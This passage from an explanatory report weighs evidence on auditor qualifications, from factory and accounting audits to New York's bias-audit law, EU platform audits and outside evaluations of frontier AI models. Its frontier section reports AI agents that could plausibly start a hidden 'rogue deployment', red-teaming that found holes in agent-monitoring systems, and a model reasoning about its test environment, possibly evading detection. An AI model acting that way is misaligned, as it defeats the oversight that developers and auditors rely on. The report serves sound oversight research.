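| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more in-house course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all female, compared with all male | 0.35 more |
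| The team was mixed, compared with all male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More of the team had trained in a certification scheme such as SA8000 | No clear difference |
| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

The training results are probably the most useful for anyone designing a certificate. The in-house courses taught practical skills, such as interpreting a country's labour laws and spotting payroll records that a manager had falsified. Seven extra courses were associated with about one more reported violation. Experience also helped, but each further year at the company added less than the one before. Graduate degrees and training in a particular scheme's rules had no measurable effect. But only about 13% of teams had a member with a graduate degree, so the study is less informative about degrees than its size suggests.

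The effect of who paid for the audit is in the same direction as in the Gujarat trial but much smaller. Buyers usually decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they didn't base this on a factory's record. If so, suppliers probably weren't paying for audits mostly when they expected to do well.

A bigger weakness is that nobody re-inspected the factories to check which teams were right, so a team that reported more violations may have been more observant or just more pedantic. The audit company also assigned its staff by language and availability, not at random. The researchers found no sign that this had distorted the results but couldn't rule it out.

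The gender result might depend on the kind of work. Most workers in these industries are women and most managers are men, and auditors told the researchers that female workers spoke more openly to women. An auditor's gender could matter when she interviews the staff of Larkfield, the fictional maker of hiring software, but there is less reason to expect an effect when she runs CVs through the program.

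Reporting a violation doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), found that monitoring was more likely to be accompanied by better labour standards under some conditions than others. This fits the Gujarat findings, where the plants that reduced their pollution were those with the most to fear from the regulator.

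### Longer study for accountants

Certification schemes often require years of education because these are easy to check. American accounting provides a large natural experiment on whether extra education helps. To become a certified public accountant (CPA), a candidate once needed 120 semester hours of college study, usually four years. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, and every other state eventually followed. Supporters of this "150-hour rule" said it would attract better candidates and improve audits.

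States adopted the rule at different times, so researchers can compare states that had just adopted it with states that hadn't yet. Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used this method and found fewer new accountants in states that had adopted the rule, and no sign that they were better accountants.

The working-paper version, Barrios (2021), uses university-level data on people taking the CPA exam for the first time between 1984 and 2004. Their number fell by about 15% under the rule, after rising 21% in the year before it took effect, presumably because candidates hurried to avoid it. The number who passed all four parts of the exam in one sitting fell by 10% and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the rule did not clearly deter weak candidates more than strong ones. It may have put off able students because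 they had better-paid things to do with a fifth year.

To study quality after the exam, Barrios collected the online CVs of more than 17,000 CPAs in 11 states. Those who had qualified under the rule were promoted no faster than other CPAs, stayed no longer at their firms and left public accounting at about the same rate. The writing in their job descriptions, a rough test of communication skills, was no more complex.

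These measures are indirect. A firm may promote an accountant for bringing in clients rather than for catching errors in the clients' accounts, and people choose what to put in an online CV. Every version of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reports the fall in entry, but the career results differ between versions. An earlier draft reported that accountants under the rule left public accounting faster and earned more, whereas the later versions report similar rates of leaving.

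A second team, Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), has since reached similar conclusions from different records in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*. They used state lists of licensed accountants and estimated each person's race from their name. Entry fell by 26% among Black and Hispanic accountants and by 14% among white and Asian ones. The declines were concentrated in the states that offered students the least financial aid, so the cost of a fifth year was probably an important reason.

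Sutherland and colleagues also looked for benefits of the rule. After it took effect, fewer candidates passed the exam at the first attempt and more passed at a later one. Accountants who qualified under the rule were disciplined as often as their predecessors, both for serious offences such as tax fraud and for missed paperwork. Employers' job advertisements showed no new preference for the extra year. Discipline is a better measure of conduct than promotion, but only about 0.5% of CPAs ever face it, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. One result did favour the rule, which was associated with longer careers in the profession. The increase was about five months greater for minority accountants, perhaps because the licence helped convince employers of their ability.

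Education may still help auditors. Most states let candidates fill the extra 30 hours with almost any subject, so the rule tested more college rather than more training in auditing. The practical courses in the supply-chain study had better results. An AI auditing certificate that required a master's degree in any field would risk repeating the accountants' experience, and a 15% fall in entrants would do more harm in a field already short of people. The evidence for requiring practice in testing models is stronger, but indirect.

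### What should carry over to AI

The Gujarat reform relied on cheap second measurements. The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same spot with the same equipment, typically ten days after the auditor. Some AI audits would be even easier to repeat, because a stored copy of Larkfield's software should give the same CV the same score each time, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. If the law required companies to keep the audited version and the test data, a regulator could have a second auditor rerun a sample of bias tests and compare the results. Regulators could try random assignment, central payment and repeat tests together on hiring software without waiting for better science.

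Audits of dangerous abilities in the most advanced models are harder to check. Suppose an auditor reports that a model can't give useful help with a biological weapon. If a second auditor also fails to get such help, that doesn't show the first was right, since a more skilful questioner might succeed. There is also no agreed number to compare with a legal limit, and each repeat means letting another outsider into a confidential system. A second audit could still show whether the first auditor ran the tests she reported, but it would give the regulator much less evidence about whether her conclusion was true.

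Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. The pool for frontier AI is small, and strict independence rules would shrink it further. Brundage and colleagues want individual auditors to have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

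How long an auditor should stay with one company is a harder question. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where a client takes a long time to understand, as in financial auditing, which is surely true of a large AI developer. The supply-chain data support changing auditors more often, because teams with a returning auditor reported fewer violations, but the difference was only 0.3 violations out of 6.5. For a complicated company, a fixed term of a few years seems better than a new auditor every year.

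The findings on unconscious bias probably apply to AI auditing at least as strongly as to accounting. Moore and colleagues chose cases that the accounting rules did not resolve, and an AI auditor faces such cases more often because her field has fewer settled rules. Precise criteria would reduce the opportunity for bias. Having someone with no tie to the client decide the closest cases would also help, though none of these studies tested that.

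More honest reports may achieve little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and did. If an AI company faces no consequence for bad audit results, even a fully successful reform of auditors might not change its systems.

Where repeat measurements can't settle who is right, a regulator could borrow an idea from the economist David Rahman, whom Duflo and colleagues cite. The overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Polluting a river to test an auditor would be unacceptable, but a developer could give an AI auditor a copy of a model with a hidden fault, under the regulator's supervision. An auditor who missed the fault would have to explain why, while one who reported it would have shown skill and candour, at least with the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

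## The record of laws that already require AI audits

Two laws have required outside audits of automated systems for long enough to leave a public record. New York City has enforced its requirement for yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which released their first audit reports in late 2024. Neither law makes auditors pass a test or hold a certificate, so both governments created demand for audits before deciding who was qualified to do them.

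### How a New York bias audit works

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

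The rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition does not require any skill or training, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

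The main calculation is simple. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor divides that rate by the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations such as Asian women.

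American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. The tool in the city's example selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 against white men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may therefore leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as she explains why and reports the group's numbers and selection rate. The 17 women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants, so she could omit the example's only ratio below 0.8. This is statistically defensible, but it means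 that the smallest groups may never get a ratio.

Many tools, like Larkfield's, score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's, but the required calculation would not show this gap.

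### Few employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. Eighteen of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

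The study can't establish that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could buy the same software from Larkfield, and the one that gave its score slightly less weight than an interview would need no audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, or tell whether a missing audit means that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

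Their follow-up survey gives some idea of how employers used this discretion. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Whether that change helped applicants depends on how fair its human recruiters are.

A longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more audits but not many. Hundreds of hours of searching had turned up 44 reports by November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The search found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, though some of the employers without a new report may have stopped using the tool.

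Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. These employers' lawyers may well have recommended this, because a published ratio below 0.8 could attract a federal investigation or a private lawsuit that costs far more than the fines. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, and later ones cost up to $1,500 for each day of use, or $547,500 over a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation.

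### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. If both are right, employers mainly published the good results.

Gerchick and colleagues report what looks like a much worse record, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. A report often contains dozens of ratios, so a few low ones can be spread over many audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection of audits. Every low ratio in it came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

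Missing data make even these figures doubtful. Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left some people out for this reason. Several left out far more people than they counted. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and a further *x* applicants gave no information. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between these limits:

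s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The city's example has 250 people of unknown race or sex. The selection rate for Black applicants could therefore be as low as 170 ÷ 640, or 26.6%, or as high as 420 ÷ 640, or 65.6%. Dividing these limits by the white selection rate gives a range of 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the reported ratio of 0.84. Across the published audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption.

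The assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make a reported pass weak evidence of fairness.

Auditors caused other faults themselves. An impact ratio can't exceed 1, because its denominator is the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. One set of test data consisted of scores from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about the tool, and another produced identical selection rates for every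 group. The audit based on random numbers may still have been legal, because the city deliberately set no requirements for test data.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. This matters because employers set different cut-off scores, and a tool that is fair at one cut-off may be unfair at another.

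### Auditors who disagreed about their job

Lara Groves, who later co-wrote *Going pro?*, led the companion study of the people doing this work, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024). Her team interviewed 16 practitioners and experts during the law's first months. The interviewees had backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology, and each tended to regard their own background as the right preparation.

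Their services varied just as much. Some prepared a client's data for an audit, some did the audit, some advised the client on how to reduce bias, and some certified that another auditor had worked properly. Several firms did more than one of these. A few interviewees thought giving advice was incompatible with being an auditor and refused to be called auditors. Others said they did better audits after helping a client organise its data. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no equivalent. For some early audits, the employer even used another of its own departments, which it considered independent.

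Getting the data was often the hardest part. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors hold much of the information and may treat it as a trade secret. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the team had to be aggressive to get what it needed. Nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. Some clients had no record of applicants' race or sex. The city forbids auditors to guess these, but interviewees said others in the field still inferred them from names, and one client without data on sex assumed an even split.

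One auditor pointed out in an interview that the guidance contained almost nothing on how to sample data, so anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied ever doing so. Nobody routinely repeats the calculations, so the chance of exposure, q in the false-pass model, must be close to zero.

Accreditation would have helped with some of this. An assessor who reviewed finished audits would have noticed the random test data and the ratios above 1, and a code of conduct could have settled whether auditors may also advise. But even a perfectly trained auditor can't make an employer admit that its tool is covered, make it publish a result its lawyers want to withhold, or recover information that applicants never gave. Those problems probably weakened the law more than bad auditing did, so accreditation alone would not have fixed it.

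Some auditors said in interviews that the law had led clients to write down for the first time what their tools did and to discuss who was responsible for them. Such a benefit would not show up in counts of published audits. However, these auditors had an interest in seeing this benefit, since several sold advice on such matters and two found it more lucrative than auditing.

### The state's review of the city's enforcement

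DCWP, the city department in charge of the law, enforces it mainly by responding to complaints. It testified to the city council that it took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints. The low number is weak evidence that employers are complying, because an applicant can complain only if she knows that a tool rejected her, and employers inclined to break the law are especially unlikely to tell her.

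In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The department had received two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls to see whether complaints would reach the right office, and nine did not.

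RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 may not be violations, since the state's reviewers faced some of the same uncertainty as the Cornell students about which tools the law covers. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that the department wasn't looking very hard.

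The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The city has promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI also expects stricter enforcement and says employers should prepare for it, but DCI sells bias audits and would benefit, so its forecast warrants some caution. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

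### Europe's rules for auditing large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services and places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. AI is only part of what auditors examine under the Act. They check how a platform assesses the risks of the recommender systems that decide what users see, but also, for example, how it handles reports of illegal content and labels its advertisements.

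Article 37 of the Act, reproduced online in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires each platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and pay for it. The platform must also cooperate with its auditors, including by giving them access to all relevant data and premises and answering their questions.

Article 37 is much more specific than New York's law about who may do the work:

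- **Independence.** The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform. It can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the preceding 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12.
- **Rotation.** An audit firm may audit the same platform under the Act for at most ten consecutive years.
- **Fees.** The fee can't depend on the result.
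- **Expertise.** The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics.

No public authority tests whether a firm meets these conditions. The European Commission's delegated regulation on audits, a supplementary law, sets out how the platform verifies its auditor's abilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The platform therefore chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether it is qualified. For some of its checks, the EU's AI Act instead relies on notified bodies that member states designate.

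The delegated regulation also requires auditors to aim for "reasonable assurance", a financial auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. They estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each duty and plan their tests accordingly, by examining the platform's internal controls or testing its systems directly. Their conclusion on the platform's compliance with each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the report is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

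### Who did the European audits and what they found

The accounting firms KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all the audits in the first round, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. The exceptions were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia and is also one of the most frequent auditors under New York's law. Many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms. The expertise rule may have favoured large firms, but the size of the job would have favoured them too. Auditors assessed the 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

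By KPMG's count, 18 of the 19 services received an adverse or qualified opinion, meaning that the auditor found at least some non-compliance or couldn't fully confirm compliance. These auditors were willing to criticise clients who paid them, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the false-pass model. But a single failure among 178 duties rules out a positive overall opinion, so almost no large company will get one. An auditor can therefore appear strict by reporting small faults and still be lenient on the questions that matter most to the client.

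The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, criticises auditors in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) for leaving unjustified gaps and for their apparent reluctance to interpret the law or assess the broader risks of recommender systems. It also points to compliance benchmarks that platforms had defined for themselves. If a platform decides what counts as a prompt response to a complaint, the auditor may confirm that the platform met its target without assessing whether the target was adequate.

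This reluctance has an innocent explanation. Accountants are used to detailed standards, but the Act requires judgements with little precedent, such as whether a measure against a social risk is "reasonable" or "effective". A wrong guess could expose the firm to criticism from both the client and the regulator, so it is safer to check that a procedure exists.

FTI was more critical than its peers and gave X unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced it with BDO for the second round. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) treats the change as X's response to the criticism. X may have had other reasons, such as price, but other auditors will have noticed that it replaced a strict one. The ten-year rotation rule only limits how long an auditor can stay, so a platform can still replace one after a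 single year.

FTI's report could mean that FTI was the stricter firm or that X complied less than other platforms. Each platform had one auditor, so it is impossible to separate the firm's standards from the client's conduct. Comparing FTI's report on X with BDO's wouldn't settle the question, since X could have changed its systems between the two.

Most platforms published their second-round audit reports in late November 2025, and this appears to be the latest round that analysts have compared across companies. It covered 23 services, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* says it revealed problems with transparency and user protection. Much of the comparative work comes from the auditors, including KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Academic work has been slower. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studies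 the 19 first-round services and is, to the best of her knowledge, the first academic analysis of the reports.

It is unclear how much the Commission relies on the audits. The delegated regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, calls them "one among several sources of information and analysis" for regulators. Bernard (2025) notes in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* that the platforms were releasing their second-round reports while the Commission prepared its first fine under the Act. The Commission imposed that fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025. The fine can't be credited to the audit, because it followed the Commission's own investigation, which had begun before FTI's report appeared.

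### The two laws compared

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's qualifications | Independence and impartiality only | Proven expertise and ethics as well, which the platform verifies |
| Access | No right to the vendor's data | All relevant data and premises |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The audit report, minus confidential parts, and the platform's response |
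| After a bad result | No duty under this law | Carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation, with each day counting separately | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

The biggest practical difference is that the European Commission publicly names the platforms its law covers, whereas New York lets employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. A missing European report would therefore be obvious within days. This difference probably explains more of the gap in publication than the fines do, although the threat of losing 6% of turnover must also push platforms to comply.

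European auditors also have a legal right to the evidence, which New York's auditors had to negotiate for. But the complaints about shallow work on recommender systems suggest that some European auditors did not fully use that right.

Publishing audits in Europe also lets outsiders compare platforms on a single duty, because all the audits cover the same list. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* does this for the labelling of influencers' paid posts. New York's reports, by contrast, came in many formats, and some employers erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public collection of all audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting. These changes would be cheap to introduce and wouldn't require settling the harder arguments about who should be an auditor.

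The two laws are closer on auditor qualifications than their wording suggests. Europe's criteria are stricter, but in both places no independent body examines auditors before they start or routinely repeats their work afterwards.

### Learning from laws without a control group

Neither law had a comparison group like the one in the Gujarat trial, but some conclusions don't need one. An impact ratio above 1 violates the formula regardless of what happens in other cities. The Comptroller's repeat inspection is good evidence of weak enforcement because two teams looked at the same companies. One well-documented case, such as X changing its auditor, is enough to show that a law permits a practice.

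It is unclear whether the law has reduced discrimination. Hardly any employers published impact ratios before it, so there is no baseline, and those who publish now are not typical. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If all the employers with good results publish and only five of the others do, the public sees five bad results out of 55, or 9%. The published average could then improve from year to year because employers hid more bad results, even if their tools had become less fair.

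Europe has the opposite difficulty, because the law covers every platform above the size threshold and there are no similar unaudited platforms to compare them with. If platforms do better in later audit rounds, the cause could be the audits, the Commission's fines or more practice with the paperwork.

Vendors' records may already contain better evidence on New York's law. A company like Larkfield, which sells the same software to employers inside and outside the city, could compare how selection rates changed in each place after July 2023. The comparison would be imperfect because employers outside New York may have changed their practices too, and it would need information on race and sex that many applicants never gave. In Europe, the Commission could pay a second firm to repeat part of a platform's audit.

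## Trial audits and joint tests of advanced AI models

Outside teams have examined several of the most advanced AI models, usually at the developer's invitation rather than under a legal requirement. The fullest public record comes from METR, a California nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Government institutes have also tested models jointly, and Singapore has paired testing firms with businesses that use AI.

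Few of these exercises were audits in ISO's strict sense, because the testers seldom had fixed criteria to judge against. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "auditing" for the risk that humans lose control of AI, since there are no settled ways to measure it. Developers also want outsiders partly for extra help, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists supplementing a company's expertise as one purpose of third-party assessment.

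### What developers gave METR

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provided the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, an interface for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and described some incidents inside the company.

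In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says both sides understood this approval as a check for confidential material, and that it did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

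Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already agreed to looser terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

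None of the four companies could veto that report, but any of them could have left quietly before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. The companies could also redact non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant.

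METR's longest stay inside one company was at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

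Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 are somewhat better for METR. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require redactions only in predefined categories, but it decides what falls into those categories. It has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support such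 embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

### Working without a fee

METR accepts no payment for its assessments and is funded mainly by donations. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests advanced models.

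Under the false-pass model, relying on donations removes only part of the pressure on METR. It has no future fees to protect, but it can lose access, which it needs to do this kind of work.

METR has nevertheless criticised a company that gives it access. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about overall risk. A METR employee had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic later gave METR more access, whereas X replaced FTI after a critical audit. Anthropic's choice is encouraging, but it was voluntary, and another developer could replace a critical auditor as X did.

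### What each kind of access can support

An auditor's conclusions can't go much further than her access. The main kinds of access build on one another, though a company may grant one without the rest:

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Faults that appear in its answers | What it could do without safeguards |
| A version with fewer safeguards, plus raw reasoning | Its abilities, and some of its reasons for acting | Whether it hides an ability or leaves reasons unwritten |
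| Weights and training data | Abilities that retraining brings out, and possible causes of faults | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Internal documents, logs and staff interviews | Whether the company's public claims match its own evidence | Whether staff have withheld something |

Queries alone can prove that a model has a fault far more easily than they can rule one out. If an auditor sends *n* random queries and sees no failure, she can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 queries without a failure, that limit is one in 1,000, so a model that handles a billion conversations could still fail a million times. This calculation assumes that her queries resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way during testing.

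The second assumption is becoming harder to defend. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. An auditor who saw only the model's answers could easily miss this. If future models misbehave less in tests, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests don't provide.

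Access to a model doesn't give an auditor access to the company that developed it. METR could test DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's involvement because anyone can download the weights. But an auditor can't learn from the weights what DeepSeek's staff know about the models or how they use them. It also matters which version of a model is tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further before release, so Apollo's verdict did not automatically apply to the version customers received.

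Internal documents made the biggest difference in METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a disagreement that querying the models could not have revealed.

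An auditor with deeper access learns more than she is allowed to publish. Readers of METR's assessment have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, so they have more reason to want proof that the evaluators are competent and independent.

The auditor must also be able to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing. Even so, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Certifying an auditor's technical skill would do little to show that her firm can protect secrets, so somebody would have to inspect the firm as well.

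### Assurance levels and AEF-1

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that Brundage founded. In the proposal's definition of frontier AI auditing, outside auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

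Brundage and colleagues propose sorting audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the best of current practice. At higher levels, auditors have fuller access and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. This could make the results strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues suggest level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

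Publishing an audit's level would help customers tell two weeks of queries from a year inside the company, which they couldn't do from the word "audited" alone. But the level doesn't describe the auditor, and a careless one with excellent access could still miss an obvious fault. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask separately for auditors who are independent, expert and well governed.

AEF-1 is a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network of twelve research organisations, founded and chaired by the nonprofit Transluce. The standard, titled in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, covers the terms on which evaluators work more than their skill, so an evaluator could meet it and still be bad at testing models.

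Bak-Coleman finds other gaps in AEF-1's independence rules. The employment check misses recent jobs and past consulting, and the rules are lenient about family ties and friendships. Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the audited company owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. An evaluator controlled by a rival would have a reason to fail a good model, whereas the usual worry is that an evaluator will pass a bad one.

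*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping staff, boards and charitable funders among the Forum's members. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties don't prove that anyone has softened a report, and a ban on everyone with industry experience would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. A waiting period between working for a company and evaluating it would be more practical.

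In its September 2026 letter, the Forum takes a different approach to competence. It asks each company to embed several evaluators with relevant technical expertise and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from the company staff's. A disagreement would at least alert readers that one of the evaluators might be wrong.

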